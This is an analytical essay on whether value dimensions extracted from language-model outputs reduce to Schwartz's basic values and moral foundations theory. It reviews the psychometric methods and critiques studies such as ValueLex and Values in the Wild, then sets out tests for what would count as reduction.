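# Do value dimensions derived from language models reduce to Schwartz's values and moral foundations?

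## Schwartz's values, moral foundations and dimensions drawn from model text

Psychologists describe what people care about by where they fall on a small number of dimensions. Two widely used sets of dimensions come from Schwartz's theory of basic values, which covers the goals people pursue in life, and moral foundations theory, which covers the concerns behind their judgments of right and wrong. More recently, researchers have drawn value dimensions from the output of large language models and given them names such as Competence, Character, Integrity and Rationality. Some of these researchers say the new dimensions differ from human values.

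A value dimension derived from a language model reduces to the human frameworks, meaning Schwartz's values and the moral foundations taken together, if it carries no reliable information beyond them. Whether it does is partly a matter of names, since a dimension with a new name may measure something the frameworks already cover. Suppose that language models often list "accuracy" and "efficiency" among their values, and a researcher groups these words under the name Competence. Schwartz's theory already contains a value called achievement, whose original definition includes the words "demonstrating competence". If a model's Competence score could be predicted from its achievement score, apart from measurement error, Competence would be an existing dimension under a new name. Testing for reduction requires fairly exact definitions of the human values and foundations, and a few statistical terms.

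### Schwartz's ten basic values

Shalom Schwartz built on the work of Milton Rokeach, who had people rank 36 values, such as equality and obedience, by their importance as guiding principles. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, point out that the ranking gave no way to predict how one value would relate to another. Schwartz provided one by grouping values according to the motive behind them. He started with eleven types but dropped spirituality after it did not emerge as a separate value in his data from 20 countries.

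In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that holds across situations, varies in importance and guides a person's life. He derives ten values from three requirements of human existence: biological needs, coordination with other people, and the survival of groups. Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating before comparing scores, because importance is relative and someone who rates every value as very important reveals little about their priorities.

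The table lists the ten basic values. The right-hand column shows how *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided them into nineteen.

| Basic value | Central goal | Values in the 2012 refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Self-direction–thought, self-direction–action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation |
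| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Achievement |
| Power | Status, and control of people and resources | Power–dominance, power–resources, face |
| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Security–personal, security–societal |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | Conformity–rules, conformity–interpersonal |
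| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Tradition, humility |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |

Schwartz arranges the values on a circle. Neighboring values share a motive, so a person can easily pursue both at once. Achievement sits beside power because seeking success tends to strengthen one's social position. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement lies across from benevolence because pursuing one's own success takes time away from helping others, and stimulation lies across from tradition because pursuing novelty undermines old customs.

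The circle divides into four higher-order groups. Self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism), and openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz reports this structure of conflicts and compatibilities in samples from 67 nations, although people within each nation differ greatly in which values they prioritize.

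Because Schwartz's values are arranged in a circle, an outside variable that correlates most strongly with one value should have steadily weaker correlations with the others in both directions around the circle. A dimension that measures achievement should therefore show the whole pattern, including a positive correlation with power and a negative one with benevolence. A single high correlation with achievement would be much weaker evidence that the dimension measures it.

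Schwartz concedes that nobody can definitively settle whether the ten values cover everything, but he describes one test similar to the question about language models. Local researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values that mattered in their culture and that they thought he might have missed. They assigned each item in advance to the basic value it seemed to express. The added items correlated as expected with the established items for those values, and no eleventh value appeared in the analyses.

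The 2012 refinement complicates this a little. From the start, Schwartz had described the circle of values as a continuum, like the color spectrum, and his divisions of it as arbitrary. In the refinement, he and his colleagues divided it into 19 values and tested them on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. In 80 percent of the samples, at least 17 of the 19 values had their own regions on a statistical map of the answers, though benevolence and universalism appeared in the reverse of the predicted order in all 15. Two of the values, face and humility, had no clear place in the original scheme. Face, the wish to protect one's public image, filled a gap between power and security. Humility had been covered by some of the items for tradition but not recognized as a separate value.

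So a dimension can be distinct from each of the ten basic values and still lie between two of them on Schwartz's circle. Such a dimension may well be useful, because finer values can explain more than broad ones. The finer values explained 16.5 percent of the differences in how much people agreed that it is hard to get ahead without lots of money, while the broad ones explained 14.3 percent. But finding such a dimension would not show that language models have values of a kind unknown in people.

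### Definitions that decide the comparison

How Competence relates to Schwartz's values depends largely on the version of the theory. The original definition of achievement was personal success through demonstrating competence according to social standards. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues shortened it to "success according to social standards" and explicitly dropped competence. They drew on research that distinguishes performance motivation, the wish to do well in the eyes of others, from mastery motivation, the wish to be good at something by an absolute or personal standard. They decided that achievement means performance and connected mastery with self-direction, since cultivating one's own abilities and reaching one's own goals both involve competence in the mastery sense.

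The three achievement items in their questionnaire follow the narrower reading. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to themselves. The achievement portraits describe someone who thinks it is important to be ambitious, someone who wants to be very successful, and someone who wants people to admire his achievements. An assistant that does arithmetic correctly because it values accuracy for its own sake has little in common with any of these. The older Schwartz Value Survey does include "capable" among its achievement items, and that item clearly resembles Competence.

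The decision to drop competence was conceptual rather than empirical, though. Schwartz and colleagues looked for separate subtypes of personal success and demonstrated competence but found no sign of them in their maps of the answers, and in a reanalysis of survey data all the achievement items loaded on one factor. People who care about being capable also tend to care about succeeding. Ten years later Schwartz (2022) still linked the two, writing that success by social standards "may affirm one's sense of competence". We would need to test whether the link also holds for language models, because we cannot tell from the definition alone.

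Integrity and Character raise a similar difficulty with benevolence. Benevolence–dependability means being a reliable and trustworthy member of one's group. The final analysis measures it with two items, one about being a dependable and trustworthy friend and the other about wanting to be someone companions can rely on completely. A third item, on loyalty, fit caring better. The older survey also counted "honest" and "responsible" as benevolence, but the new questionnaire left both out, and none of its 57 items concerns honesty as such. A researcher who compares Integrity with the new questionnaire alone might find little overlap simply because of these omissions.

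Conformity–rules is compliance with rules, laws and formal obligations. One of its items describes a person who thinks it is important to follow rules even when nobody is watching. Conformity–rules can look much like dependability, since both lead people to cooperate. Schwartz distinguishes benevolence from conformity by motive, because benevolence is an internal reason to cooperate, while people conform to avoid bad consequences for themselves. A list of words such as "responsibility" and "compliance" does not record the motive.

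Schwartz divides security into personal security, which is safety in one's immediate surroundings, and societal security, which is safety and stability in the wider society. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, but personal security did not. Neither part covers data protection, which may well be what "security" means in text written by a language model.

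Universalism differs from benevolence mainly in whom it covers. Benevolence concerns people with whom one is in frequent contact, while universalism includes equality and justice for all (concern), the natural environment (nature), and acceptance of people unlike oneself (tolerance). The boundary is less clear for an assistant than for a person with family and friends, because the assistant's user is a stranger and also the only party it deals with. "Helpfulness" could therefore belong to either value.

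### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory starts from how people make moral judgments. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that the moralities of different cultures grow out of a few shared intuitions, which arise quickly and without much reasoning. The original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (called purity in newer work). Care is about avoiding physical and emotional harm to others. Loyalty is about cooperating within one's group and competing with outsiders. Authority is about deferring to legitimate leaders and defending traditions, and sanctity is about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination. Theorists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations because they hold groups together.

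*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, later split fairness into equality, the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the intuition that rewards should match merit or contribution. A person can want hard work to be rewarded and also want less inequality, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Across 19 national samples of roughly 200 people each, scores on equality and proportionality had an average correlation of only .21, ranging from −.04 in Belgium to .47 in the United Arab Emirates. Proportionality does not cover Competence, even though it involves merit, because it concerns who deserves what, and a person can want to be accurate without holding any view on that.

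Researchers measure the foundations with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The first version, MFQ-1, has 30 items. For half of them, respondents say how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, for instance whether some people were treated differently from others. For the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements. Atari and colleagues found the relevance format troublesome and dropped it. Their MFQ-2 has 36 statements, six for each of six foundations, and respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them or their opinions.

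The MFQ-2 is a good but uneven yardstick. Several of its purity items fit their factor poorly, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing countries on purity. Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, analyzed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana and recovered the six foundations, but found only weak support for the two broader groups above them. They also cite work in the United States and the United Kingdom in which loyalty split into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation. The founders of moral foundations theory never meant the number of foundations to be final. They set criteria for admitting new ones, including evidence that the intuition is innate and a plausible evolutionary account of it. A dimension found only in model text could not meet those two criteria, but its scores might still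 coincide with those for an existing foundation, in which case it would reduce to that foundation.

A basic value and a moral foundation can concern the same subject but differ in kind. The value is a personal goal, something a respondent wants for his or her own life or wants to bring about, while the foundation is a standard for conduct in general, including other people's. For example, Schwartz's questionnaire describes a man to whom it is important "to maintain traditional values or beliefs", while the MFQ-2 has the item "I think it is important for societies to cherish their traditional values". A person can keep family customs without caring whether society does, or the reverse. The distinction is less clear in places, since universalism–concern includes wanting everyone to be treated justly and the MFQ-2 care scale includes describing oneself as empathetic. In *Basic value orientations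 and moral foundations*, Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) expected the two frameworks to converge substantially, which matters when counting how much they cover together.

### From words to dimensions, and two ways to go wrong

Researchers who derive value dimensions from model text rely on a version of the lexical hypothesis. In personality psychology, this is the idea that the differences between people that matter in daily life end up as words in the language, so researchers can find the main dimensions of personality by collecting those words and seeing which go together. For language models, researchers instead collect and group the value words that the models produce.

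Someone has to name each group of words the procedure yields, and two errors are common at this point. The jangle fallacy is treating two measures as different constructs because their names differ. Treating Competence as distinct from Schwartz's achievement would be an example if the two are the same construct. The jingle fallacy is treating two measures as the same construct because they share a name. The label "Fairness" made this error easy for years because it covered both equality and proportionality. A model-derived dimension called Security would also make it easy if the words in it were about passwords and encryption. Researchers need to guard against both fallacies, because someone keen to avoid jangle can easily commit jingle by matching dimensions with similar labels.

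The jingle fallacy, in which different things are assumed to be the same because they share a name, can also arise when the respondents are models. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to give psychological tests to language models and raises the problem of construct equivalence, which is whether "personality" or "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person. It defines a construct in a model as a systematic pattern in the model's responses, with no claim about an inner state behind it. A test of reduction needs only such patterns, but a questionnaire that measures achievement well in people may measure something else in a model, or nothing stable.

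### Correlation, factors, loadings and reliability

Below, "respondent" means anything that receives a score, whether a person, a model, or a model combined with a particular prompt or sampling setting.

A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across respondents. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Suppose five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on Competence and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 on achievement. Both sets have a mean of 3. Multiplying each model's difference from the mean on one score by its difference on the other, then adding the products, gives 8. If the two sets matched exactly, the sum would be 10, so *r* = 8/10 = .80. The square of a correlation is the share of variance (differences between respondents) that the two scores have in common, which is 64 percent here. For equality and proportionality, whose average *r* is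 .21, it is about 4 percent.

A factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer from items that vary together. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, describe factor analysis as a way of finding groups of items that people answer more like one another than like the scale's other items. If a scale has three statements about success and three about obeying rules, and answers correlate at about .5 within each set and about zero between the sets, the analysis will return two factors, one for each set. The researcher then interprets the items to name the factors, here "achievement" and "conformity".

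A loading measures how strongly an item is linked to a factor, and a standardized loading can be read much like a correlation. In the 2012 data from nine samples that used a six-point scale, the item on being very successful loaded .73 on the achievement factor and the item on ambition loaded .50. Squaring these loadings gives the share of each item's variance that the factor explains, 53 and 25 percent. Multiplying them gives the correlation that the shared factor produces between the two items, about .37. Items can also load on a factor they were not meant to measure. The MFQ-2 statement that people should treat the human body like a temple belongs to the purity scale, but in the analysis by Atari and colleagues it loaded .21 on purity and .37 on authority. Such cross-loadings matter when researchers analyze two instruments together, because an item from one may group with items from the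 other.

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that is not measurement error. Researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and with the average correlation between them. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄*, the standardized version is

α = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

Three items with an average correlation of .46 have an alpha of 1.38/1.92, or .72, which is what Schwartz and colleagues report for achievement on the six-point scale. About 28 percent of the variance in that score is therefore error. Humility's alpha was only .49, so about half of its variance was error. Many researchers treat .70 as the lowest acceptable alpha. When Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ-1 scales for care and fairness to 840 people in the United States and India, both fell below that level, at .66 and .64.

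Low reliability weakens a scale's correlations with other measures. A noisy Competence score can therefore look independent of achievement even if the two measure the same thing.

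## Checking how the new dimensions were made

How researchers build a dimension limits what any later test can find. If they take its words from Schwartz's questionnaires, it will overlap with his values regardless of the model. If their word list has nothing about ambition or success, they cannot learn whether Competence differs from achievement. It therefore makes sense to check how a dimension was built before looking at its correlations.

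*Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024) derived Competence, Character and Integrity from the words models gave when asked to list their values. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derived Rationality and four other dimensions by scoring the advice models gave to users.

### Asking models to list their values

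For their ValueLex method, Biedma and colleagues wrote 15 versions of roughly the same request, such as "List the words that most accurately represent your value system". In eight of them, they ask the model to answer as an LLM or language model, and in several others they ask what guides its responses. Someone asked what they value as a pharmacist will probably mention accuracy and confidentiality before family or pleasure. Similarly, some of the professional tone of the results may come from the questions.

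The researchers put the prompts to more than 30 models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral. To get more respondents, they ran each model under several sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word choice. This gave them 525 respondents, or at least 16 per model on average, since their list has only 32 models. Three of the 32 are versions of GPT-3.5-turbo. A higher temperature varies a model's wording but doesn't give it new priorities, as Ye and colleagues also object. The 525 respondents therefore provide far less independent information than 525 people would.

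The answers came to 43,884 words. A set of fixed rules and GPT-4's judgment reduced these to 197 distinct value terms. An exploratory factor analysis then identified terms that tend to appear in the same answers. The number of dimensions depended on the eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each factor accounts for.

The researchers then clustered the words using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings, so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. The clustering method, k-means, sorts words into a set number of groups so that each word is close to the center of its group. GPT-4 then proposed a name for each group based on its words, which was meant to keep the researchers' own preferences out of the naming. This produced three dimensions with two subdimensions each.

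| Dimension | Subdimension | Example words |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Self-Competent | accuracy, improvement, completeness, knowledge |
| Competence | User-Oriented | helpful, factual, cooperativeness, informative |
| Character | Social | friendliness, empathetic |
| Character | Idealistic | altruism, patriotism, environmentalism, freedom |
| Integrity | Professional | confidentiality, explainability, accessibility |
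| Integrity | Ethical | unbiased, justice |

The clustering step makes the groups hard to interpret. Two words can be grouped because the same models list both, or because they mean similar things. Patriotism, environmentalism and freedom are all causes that people support, so an embedding might place them near one another even if models that list one rarely list the others. Loadings would help distinguish between these explanations, but Biedma and colleagues report neither loadings nor alphas.

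They also conclude that the new dimensions do not conflict, whereas achievement and benevolence do conflict in people. The task format alone could produce this result, because a model listing words can write "accuracy" and "kindness" side by side without having to choose between them.

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) later scored 33 newer models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on the six ValueLex subdimensions, Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. It reused the ValueLex dimensions unchanged, so its scores don't show whether repeating the derivation with the newer models would yield the same three dimensions.

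### The same method on untuned models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then tune it to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. Biedma and colleagues repeated their procedure on models that had only been pretrained. From 183 respondents, they got 11,652 words and 564 distinct value terms. They had about a quarter as many words as before, but nearly three times as many terms. These included religion, family, money, marriage, leisure and power.

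These terms fell into four dimensions, which the researchers describe as change versus conservation and transcendence versus enhancement. These dimensions are recognizably Schwartz's four higher-order groups.

If ValueLex were unable to find human dimensions, it should have missed them here too. The contrast suggests that tuning replaces the human pattern with Competence, Character and Integrity, which is also how Biedma and colleagues interpret it. A fairly mundane possible explanation is that an untuned model continues a text rather than answering a question. Given the words "List your values", one untuned Llama model produced family, happiness, work, money, health, faith, religion and friends, much as a person might on a personal web page. A tuned model answers as an assistant and lists the qualities a good assistant should have. Competence might then be a standard for a job, and people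 have standards for their jobs too.

I would not put too much weight on the match with Schwartz, though.

GPT-4 named the groups, and its training data surely included Schwartz's theory. Only seven of the 32 models on the list are untuned, and two of those are small versions of GPT-3.

The narrower vocabulary of tuned models also limits which factors the analysis can find, because a factor depends on differences between respondents. If no tuned model ever lists "pleasure", no analysis of these lists can produce a factor for hedonism, even if the models differ considerably in how much weight they give to enjoyment when advising users.

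### Problems with counting words

Ye and colleagues searched the ValueLex word lists for terms close in meaning to each of the ten basic values. They required an embedding similarity of at least .53 and found no terms for achievement, self-direction or hedonism. This threshold seems strict, since "freedom" is in the Idealistic group and is surely related to self-direction. But the lack of achievement terms still weakens any claim that Competence is new. Biedma and colleagues themselves see elements of achievement in Competence, but their word lists apparently contained too few achievement terms to form a separate factor, so their derivation cannot show that the two are distinct.

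Ye and colleagues also criticize the use of co-occurrence. They matched each ValueLex term with the basic value closest to it in meaning, then computed how often terms for different values appeared together. Except for achievement and power, the pattern generally contradicted Schwartz's circle. They conclude that words can appear together in an answer even when the underlying values are not correlated.

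Correlating words by whether they appear in the same answers can make two names for practically the same value look like opposites. Suppose "honesty" appears in 40 of 100 answers and "truthfulness" also appears in 40. If the words were unrelated, about 16 answers would contain both. But a model that has just written "honesty" is unlikely to add "truthfulness", so perhaps only 4 answers contain both. The correlation between the two words is then (.04 − .16)/.24, or −.50.

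Still, the mismatch with Schwartz's circle might arise because the models lack the human pattern of values, in which case even a faithful method might not recover the circle. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) gave six models Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. With plain instructions, the models' answers varied little from run to run and did not reproduce the human correlations between values. GPT-4 ranked conformity–rules first and benevolence–caring 18th, while people ranked them 16th and first.

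### Scoring advice instead of lists

Ye and colleagues began with a large body of model-written text from four earlier projects. One language model extracted short statements that express a value, such as "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects", and another named the values behind them. This gave 1,183 distinct values, and removing near-duplicates left 123. ValueLex, one of the four sources, supplied 745 distinct terms, more than any other. The new dimensions therefore share some source material with ValueLex's, so agreement between the two sets would not be an independent replication.

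The 693 respondents were 33 tuned models, each combined with 21 different prompts. Each respondent answered 123 questions in which a user asks for advice, with one question written for each value. An evaluator model then scored the answers for all 123 values. This method infers a model's priorities from what it recommends instead of asking it what it values.

However, the evaluator model can itself create correlations between values. If it treats "equity" and "equality" as nearly the same idea, it will give them similar scores in every answer, and the two will correlate strongly whatever the respondents are like. Ye and colleagues report that the evaluator matches psychologists' judgments about 90 percent of the time. This supports the individual scores, but the evaluator could still make the same errors when scoring similar values.

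The researchers found the dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance between respondents, then another that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. Unlike factor analysis, it does not separate shared variance from error. A plot of the variance each component explained flattened at the fifth or sixth, and the researchers kept five because those were reliable. They also dropped values that loaded unclearly or lowered reliability, which left 92 values.

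| Factor | Highest loadings | Values | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Responsibility | equity .890, empathy .885, teamwork .872 | 43 | .957 |
| Risk-Taking | challenge .812, boldness .804, adventure .798 | 24 | .919 |
| Rule-Following | realism .708, order .694, responsibility .682 | 15 | .842 |
| Self-Competence | confidence .601, impact .527, proactivity .460 | 6 | .761 |
| Rationality | objectivity .705, evidence-based .649, logic .618 | 4 | .722 |

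The five alphas look respectable, and they differ mostly because the factors differ in length. By the formula for standardized alpha, Social Responsibility's alpha of .957 for 43 values implies an average correlation of only about .34, while Rationality's alpha of .722 for four values implies about .39. Rationality's values are therefore at least as strongly correlated with each other as Social Responsibility's. All five alphas are probably somewhat too high, since the researchers chose which values to keep partly by their effect on reliability. For Self-Competence, the main table gives a confidence interval of .732 to .787, while the appendix gives .346 to .481. The appendix must be wrong, because its interval does not contain the alpha of .761.

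Comparing the words in the two studies' dimensions reveals more than comparing the labels. ValueLex puts accuracy and efficiency under Competence. In the analysis by Ye and colleagues, accuracy loads on Social Responsibility (.485) and efficiency on Rule-Following (.669). Their Self-Competence dimension consists of confidence, impact, proactivity, achievement, recognition and excellence, none of which is among the published examples for ValueLex's Self-Competent. Treating the two as the same dimension because their names are similar is the jingle fallacy. Since Self-Competence includes the word "achievement", some overlap with Schwartz's achievement is there from the start.

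The studies' findings also differ on whether value dimensions conflict. In Ye and colleagues' scores, Risk-Taking correlates negatively with Social Responsibility, Rule-Following and Rationality, so opposing dimensions appear in models under some conditions. Whether they appear may depend largely on the prompts.

### Differences that the prompts created

One of the 21 prompts is the plain "You are a helpful assistant." The other 20 are value-anchoring prompts. One concerns animal welfare, and the other 19 express the values in Schwartz's 2012 refinement, one each. The prompt for achievement, for instance, is "Answer questions as an AI assistant that desires being ambitious and successful." So 627 of the 693 respondents, or 90 percent, were instructed to hold one of Schwartz's values.

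The idea comes from Rozen and colleagues, who took their anchors from another questionnaire for Schwartz's values. They found that values next to the anchored one on the circle also score high, and that scores fall steadily with distance from it, in a wave-like pattern that appeared in five of the six models. Anchors also brought the models much closer to the human map of values. On a measure of distance from that map, where 0 is a perfect match, GPT-4 went from .92 with plain instructions to .23 with anchors, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 went from .61 to .10. Anchors were not always necessary, since Gemma 2 9B scored .12 at the higher temperature when it only answered under various people's names, against .11 with anchors.

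Rozen and colleagues succeeded in simulating the varied population they wanted, but their method is a serious confound for anyone testing whether new dimensions reduce to Schwartz's values. The simulated respondents differ largely because they were prompted to, with prompts that followed Schwartz's circle. A component analysis finds the largest differences between respondents, so it will tend to return the ones that the researchers put in.

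As a hypothetical example, suppose two models each answer under four prompts, which shift their Risk-Taking scores by −.6, −.2, .2 and .6, and one model always scores .2 higher than the other. The variance due to prompts is .20 and the variance due to models is .01, so about 95 percent of the variance comes from the prompts. Ye and colleagues do not report the real split.

The confound makes overlap with Schwartz's values easier to find, so a high correlation between Self-Competence and achievement is weaker evidence of reduction than it looks. Rationality came out as a component even though none of the prompts mentions logic, evidence or neutrality. This is some evidence that it doesn't reduce to Schwartz's values, but it is not decisive, because a prompt about pleasure or power could make an assistant's advice less objective and so create differences in Rationality indirectly.

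The same design could also hide a new dimension. No assistant is prompted to care about accuracy or thoroughness, and differences in these traits might be too small to form a component beside the large differences the anchors produce. So the absence of a ValueLex-style Competence dimension here is not good evidence against it.

Dropping the anchored respondents would leave only 33, far too few for 123 values. A better remedy, which needs no new data, is to subtract the 33 models' average score on each prompt from each model's score on that prompt, then repeat the analysis on what remains. Dimensions that still appeared would reflect differences between models rather than between instructions. Even then, the sample would be less varied than it seems, since seven of the 33 models are different sizes of Qwen1.5.

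Ye and colleagues checked consistency by measuring 17 models under the default prompt with two sets of questions. Each model's two profiles correlated at .87 on average, though the correlation was only .19 for one Mistral model. But profiles would also agree across question sets if every assistant scored high on Social Responsibility and low on Risk-Taking, so this agreement doesn't show which values vary together between models.

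### Grouping values by meaning

Both studies at least used data on how respondents differ. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead, which makes its word list more natural but its groups of values less useful for testing whether they reduce to Schwartz's values and moral foundations. The study started with 700,000 conversations between users and Anthropic's assistant Claude, and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. Claude then named the values in its own side of each conversation, which gave 3,307 distinct values. Human reviewers checked 80 conversations and accepted the extracted values in 98.8 percent of cases.

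Huang and colleagues grouped the 3,307 values by the similarity of their embeddings into 266 clusters, then 26, then five. The five final clusters are practical values (31.4 percent of all mentions), epistemic values, which concern knowledge (22.2 percent), social values (21.4 percent), protective values (13.9 percent) and personal values (11.1 percent). They specified the number five in advance, so it is not a finding.

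For privacy reasons, the researchers worked only with totals for groups of conversations. They could count how often "transparency" occurred in a given kind of task, but they had no table with a row for each respondent and a column for each value. Correlating the practical cluster with Schwartz's achievement value, or running a factor analysis, would require such a table. The taxonomy can therefore suggest items for these tests but can't replace them.

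Huang and colleagues' definition of a value also affects what they found. They count any normative consideration that appears to guide a response, so "clarity" and "thoroughness" qualify, and both are among the five most common values. Schwartz's definition is narrower. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI systems may need their own frameworks because practical and epistemic values dominate. But they also report that each of Schwartz's values has an equivalent in their taxonomy, so the difference they document is mainly in how often the values appear.

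Other researchers applied the same clustering method to text about human problems in *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-4o name the value behind each option in 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit. Clustering sorted the 2,288 values into four groups, called Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. These look very similar to Schwartz's openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

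This resembles the result for untuned models. Material about people's lives gives Schwartz-like groups, and material from assistants at work gives practical and professional ones. But Chen and colleagues also chose the number of groups themselves, and GPT-4o proposed the names. Two annotators sorted a sample of the values into the four groups and mostly agreed with the clustering, which shows that the groups are understandable but not that four is the right number.

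Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared people with models more fairly in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They pooled the reasons that both gave for their judgments of moral dilemmas, extracted 3,783 value expressions, and built one taxonomy of 60 values, so any value that only models expressed could have shown up. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, though the top ten made up 81.6 percent of models' mentions and only 35.2 percent of people's. The dilemmas were about personal conduct, however, so the study provides little evidence about Competence. The clusters were also poorly separated before annotators revised them, scoring .09 on a measure whose maximum is 1.

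Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, provide some evidence on whether similarity of meaning is a sensible basis for grouping a model's values. They took values from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. They then trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' adherence to other values. If values with similar descriptions belonged together in a model, training on one should strengthen the others.

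The similarity of two value descriptions, measured with the embedding model used for the Claude taxonomy, had a rank correlation of only .05 with the effect of training. Methods based on a model's internal activity while it applied a value reached .45, out of a possible .89 or so. Liu and colleagues then used their representations to regroup 266 values adapted from the Claude taxonomy. Values that change together in training may not vary together across finished models, so this grouping is not a substitute for factor analysis either. But the .05 correlation is a good reason to distrust dimensions based on word meaning alone, and it casts doubt on the clustering step in ValueLex.

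### A checklist for reading such a study

- Where did the items come from? In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), for example, people and models sort statements whose arrangement follows Schwartz's circle by design. Finding his structure in the results would not be surprising.
- Why do the respondents differ? Different models are better than different temperatures. If prompts create the differences, look at which values the prompts name.
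- Do the groups reflect scores or meanings? Only scores can show that two values rise and fall together across respondents.
- Who chose the number of groups, and would a different number have worked as well?
- Which model did the scoring? In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o found none of the ten basic values in 35.9 percent of the morals that people drew from stories, while Gemini found none in only 4.8 percent. A large remainder outside Schwartz's theory may disappear with a change of evaluator model.
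- Do the words under a label fit it, and do they already include the names of human values?
- Does the study provide a score for each respondent on each dimension, along with loadings and reliabilities? Without these, a test of reduction has to start with new data.

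## Deciding what would count as reduction

Researchers who accept the same results can still disagree about whether Competence reduces to Schwartz's values, because "reduces" can mean different things. It can mean that every word under Competence fits somewhere in Schwartz's theory, or that a model's Competence score can be calculated from its scores on his values. The table lists five such claims and gives each a short name.

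| Claim | Meaning | Test | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every item has a home in a human framework | Independent raters assign each item to a basic value, a moral foundation or "none" | Raters agree on "none" for some items |
| Identity | The dimension equals one human construct | Correlate the two and correct for measurement error | The correlation is clearly below a threshold set beforehand |
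| Blend | The dimension is a weighted sum of several human constructs | Predict its scores from all the human scores together | Some of its reliable variance remains unexplained |
| Same space | The new set and the human set carry the same information | Predict every dimension in each set from the whole of the other set | A dimension in either set has reliable variance that the other set misses |
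| No added prediction | The dimension does not improve the prediction of an outcome | Predict the outcome from the human scores, then add the dimension | Prediction improves by more than measurement error alone would produce |

A dimension reduces to the human frameworks if it carries no reliable information beyond them, and the blend claim comes closest to this definition. Identity is the special case of a blend in which a single human construct has all the weight. The same-space claim extends the blend claim to every dimension and in both directions. Coverage differs from the other claims because it concerns what the items mean rather than how scores vary.

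### How the claims come apart

Research on people shows that a moral foundation can cover what a scale measures without being identical to it. O'Boyle and Forsyth (2021), in *Individual differences in ethics positions*, shortened a questionnaire on idealism, by which they mean the belief that one should avoid harming others. One item reads "If an action could harm an innocent other, then it should not be done." A rater would surely place it under the care foundation, but among 8,635 people, idealism correlated only .53 with care. If the two scales have reliabilities of .85 and .66, as they did in other analyses, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to about .71, still far from 1.

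Idealism does not look like a simple blend either. It correlated .42 with Schwartz's self-transcendence values. Care and self-transcendence together would explain .53² + .42², or 46 percent, of the variance in idealism if they were uncorrelated, and 31 percent if they correlated at .5. About 85 percent of the variance in idealism is reliable, so much of the reliable variance would remain unexplained. Errors in the care and self-transcendence scores account for some of this gap, and other values might account for a little more.

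Identity can also hold without coverage. Suppose Competence included "gives complete answers", which raters could not place in either framework, but the same models scored high on Competence and on conformity–rules. The scores would match even though the meanings differed. Rönkkö and Cho (2022) give a human example in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above .99 in a population, even though they are a biological and a psychological property with different causes and consequences.

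The difference between identity and blend matters most for the model-derived dimensions. If Competence were the sum of achievement and conformity–rules, and these two were uncorrelated, equally variable and measured without error, Competence would correlate .71 with each. That is too low to count as the same construct as either by any usual threshold, yet the two together would predict Competence perfectly. So a study that compares Competence with Schwartz's values one at a time and finds no very high correlation has not shown that Competence is new.

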